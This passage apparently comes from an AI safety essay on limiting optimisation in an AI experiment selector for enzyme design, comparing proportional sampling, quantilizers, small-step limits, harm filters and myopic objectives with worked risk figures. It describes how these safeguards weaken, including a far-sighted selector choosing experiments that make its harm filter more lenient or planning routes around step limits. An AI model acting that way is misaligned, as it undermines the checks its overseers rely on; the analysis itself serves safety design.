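The sampler multiplies a design's probability under a uniform random choice by at most the maximum score divided by the mean score. If that ratio is 100 for the enzyme variants, the sampler applies less than 7 bits of search, compared with 86 for the argmax, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of a uniform choice. A quantilizer gives the same kind of guarantee, but here the base distribution is uniform, whether or not a uniform choice is safe.

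The loss of information can be severe. Suppose one design in 10,000 yields 4 bits and the rest yield 0.04 bits. The ratio of the best yield to the average is about 99, and the sampler returns one of the good designs only 1% of the time. It gains an average of 0.08 bits per experiment, while an argmax gains 4.

A laboratory with these results might want to lower the temperature, a setting $T$ that makes the probability of choosing a design proportional to $s(x)^{1/T}$. At $T = 1/2$, the sampler returns a good design half the time. At $T = 1/3$, it does so 99% of the time and is almost an argmax. The ratio that limits the harm rises from 99 to 5,000 at $T = 1/2$ and to 9,900 at $T = 1/3$.

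Bengio and colleagues remark that changing the temperature can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimisers, and mention this as a way to improve the system's reasoning when it answers a question. For the experiment generator, they say only that the probability of an experiment should increase with its information gain, a condition that all three temperatures satisfy. The guarantee therefore depends on the temperature, which someone can change after the safety review.

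Repeated sampling has a similar effect. If researchers draw 100 proposals at a temperature of 1 and run the most informative one, they have a 63% chance of getting one of the good designs. The limit on harm then rises by another factor of up to 100. To keep the guarantee, the laboratory would have to restrict both the temperature and how many proposals anyone can discard.

### Smaller steps

Farquhar and colleagues say that a step in MONA should be safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm. Their more practical rule is to shrink the step to the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Natural steps in their setting include one turn of dialogue or one request to a website.

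These rules can disagree when the step is a design. Choosing a protein sequence is a single step, but nobody can reliably predict from the sequence everything the protein will do, whereas people can easily evaluate a long protocol for washing glassware. The relevant measure of a step's size is how much harm the worst design in the space could do, which somebody has to judge.

A reviewer could judge each design after the selector has chosen it, but by then the search may have favoured one that looks harmless. The predictor could be used instead, but the limit on designs would then be only as good as the forecasts behind the score. The person who defines the design space is probably best placed to judge, because they can consider what the whole class of designs could do before the search starts. This is feasible for small changes to a familiar protein but much harder for programs.

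The enzyme laboratory could allow at most two amino acid changes per round, starting from a variant it has already tested. This leaves 68,971 designs and cuts the search from 86 bits to about 16. The laboratory would also see how each variant behaves before moving further from it. This evidence is useful, although even a single change can sometimes alter what a protein does.

The selector can still reach any of the $20^{20}$ variants within ten rounds, but it will not take the first step towards those that need three or more changes at once, where no smaller set of changes raises the score. Similarly, a greedy selector won't check one coin when it needs to check both.

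### A filter in front of an argmax

A harm filter removes designs before the maximisation and leaves the maximisation itself unchanged. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that does this by estimating the probability that a design would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, with a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. The newer overview by Fornasiere and colleagues describes a similar split, in which a generator can propose ideas freely but a neutral estimator has to approve them.

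Suppose one in 10,000 of $10^{26}$ designs is harmful and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those. The number of harmful designs that remain is

$$10^{26} \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{19}$$

That is only one in ten million of the designs that pass the filter. If harm is unrelated to the score, this is also the probability that the argmax returns a harmful design, which is 1,000 times less likely than without the filter. If harmful designs tend to score badly, the risk is even lower.

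The number remaining matters if harmful designs tend to score well. The table gives the chance that the highest-scoring design is harmful. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that harmful designs score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones, as in the earlier example of informative but dangerous experiments.

| Designs compared | No filter | With the filter |
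|---|---|---|
| One million | 22% | 0.03% |
| One billion | 82% | 0.3% |
| All $10^{26}$ | Over 99.99% | 98% |

The filter works well when the search covers a million or a billion designs, but it almost fails with a full argmax. In that case, the best harmless design scores about 10.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of the $10^{19}$ remaining harmful designs scores about 11.1.

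The risk also depends on what the laboratory does after a rejection. Suppose it runs the full search without a filter, checks only the winning design and runs no experiment if that design fails. The winner is almost certainly harmful, but a harmful design passes the check only once in 1,000 times, so the risk is 0.1%. The laboratory would hardly ever run an experiment, though it would learn that its score favours harmful designs. If it instead keeps checking the next-best design until one passes, the result is the same as filtering first, and the risk is 98% again.

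A second filter that independently missed one in 1,000 harmful designs would leave $10^{16}$ of them and reduce the risk in the full search to about 3%. Bengio and colleagues suggest guarding one instance of the Scientist AI with another, but the system gives identical answers to identical queries, so a second copy asked the same question would miss the same designs. The laboratory would need a filter that was trained on different data or used a different method.

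These figures assume that the filter misses harmful designs equally often at every score, which may be too optimistic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that optimising against a reward model concentrates on the outputs where the model's errors are large and positive. Similarly, a filter that misses one harmful design in 1,000 among ordinary proposals could miss many more among the unusual ones at the top of the ranking, especially if the same predictor supplies both the score and the estimate of harm.

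*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any candidate that looks unlike typical ones. This keeps the search in a region where the predictor has more training data, but it also penalises new kinds of experiment just for being new.

### The price in scientific value

If scores are accurate and normally distributed, a quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ returns an enzyme about 4.9 standard deviations better than average, while the full argmax returns one about 10.7 better. The quantilizer therefore gets nearly half the benefit from less than a quarter of the search, measured in bits, because each further improvement is rarer than the last. In the test by Igoe and colleagues, choosing from just 16 experiments gained far more information than picking at random, which also suggests that the first few bits are worth a lot.

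The loss is even smaller if the score contains errors, and a weaker search can then produce better designs. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true value of the selected output has at most one turning point as the search gets stronger. If the value rises and then falls, a laboratory can look for the peak and stop there without losing scientific value. But it can find the peak only for effects that it measures. If it doesn't measure an enzyme's persistence in rivers, the measured value may keep rising along with the harm.

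Proportional sampling lost by far the most score in the example above, but it offers more variety. Bengio and colleagues note that maximising a reward can settle on any one good solution, whereas sampling in proportion to the reward is meant to cover all of them. A laboratory that doubts its score may prefer several different experiments to the one with the highest score.

With small steps, the loss depends on how much the parts of a design affect one another. Requiring people to understand each step can also rule out good steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because they think the risks it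 prevents are still limited.

A filter weakens the search only slightly if its false alarms are random. If it wrongly blocks a fifth of the harmless designs, the best one still passes 80% of the time, and when it doesn't, the second best is likely to be almost as good. The filter weakens the search much more if it blocks whatever is unfamiliar.

The measures also work well together. If the laboratory applies the filter and then a quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ to a uniform distribution over the remaining designs, the risk in the last row of the table falls from 98% to about 0.03%, with the same loss of about half the score. For a laboratory that thinks higher-scoring designs may be more harmful, this seems much better than relying on a better filter alone.

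### Which measures still need a myopic objective

A quantilizer's guarantee holds for any score, including one that counts effects far in the future, but it covers only one choice. The risk still adds up over many rounds, even with a myopic objective.

A myopic objective does help with harms that require a combination of choices. Suppose a catastrophe needs two particular designs in a row, and the base distribution produces that pair with probability $10^{-9}$. A quantilizer with $q = 10^{-3}$ can make each design 1,000 times as likely, and so the pair a million times as likely. A far-sighted score could use both rounds to favour the pair, but a myopic one would favour it only if each design also scored well by itself. Proportional sampling has the same weakness. If the ratio is 100, it can make the pair up to 10,000 times as likely over two rounds.

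The laboratory could avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, so that a single factor of $1/q$ covers all the rounds. But with $q = 10^{-6}$ and 100 rounds, that leaves an average of only 0.2 bits of search per round. The laboratory should also avoid using the selected designs as the next base distribution. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training to improve how it models good research over time. If the laboratory did this after each selection with $q = 0.1$, six repetitions could multiply the original risk by a million.

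If the filter learns from the experiments, the selector needs a myopic objective. A far-sighted selector could gain by choosing experiments whose results make the filter more lenient, even if those experiments were less informative. A myopic selector has no incentive to influence later rounds, though it still benefits from a design that gets past the filter in the current round.

Of the ways to weaken the search, limiting the selector to small steps depends most on myopia. With two changes per round, a far-sighted selector could plan a ten-round route to any enzyme variant and accept low scores along the way. The limit would slow it down and give people more chances to notice, but the selector could still reach every variant. A myopic selector follows such a route only if each step scores higher than the alternatives in that round.
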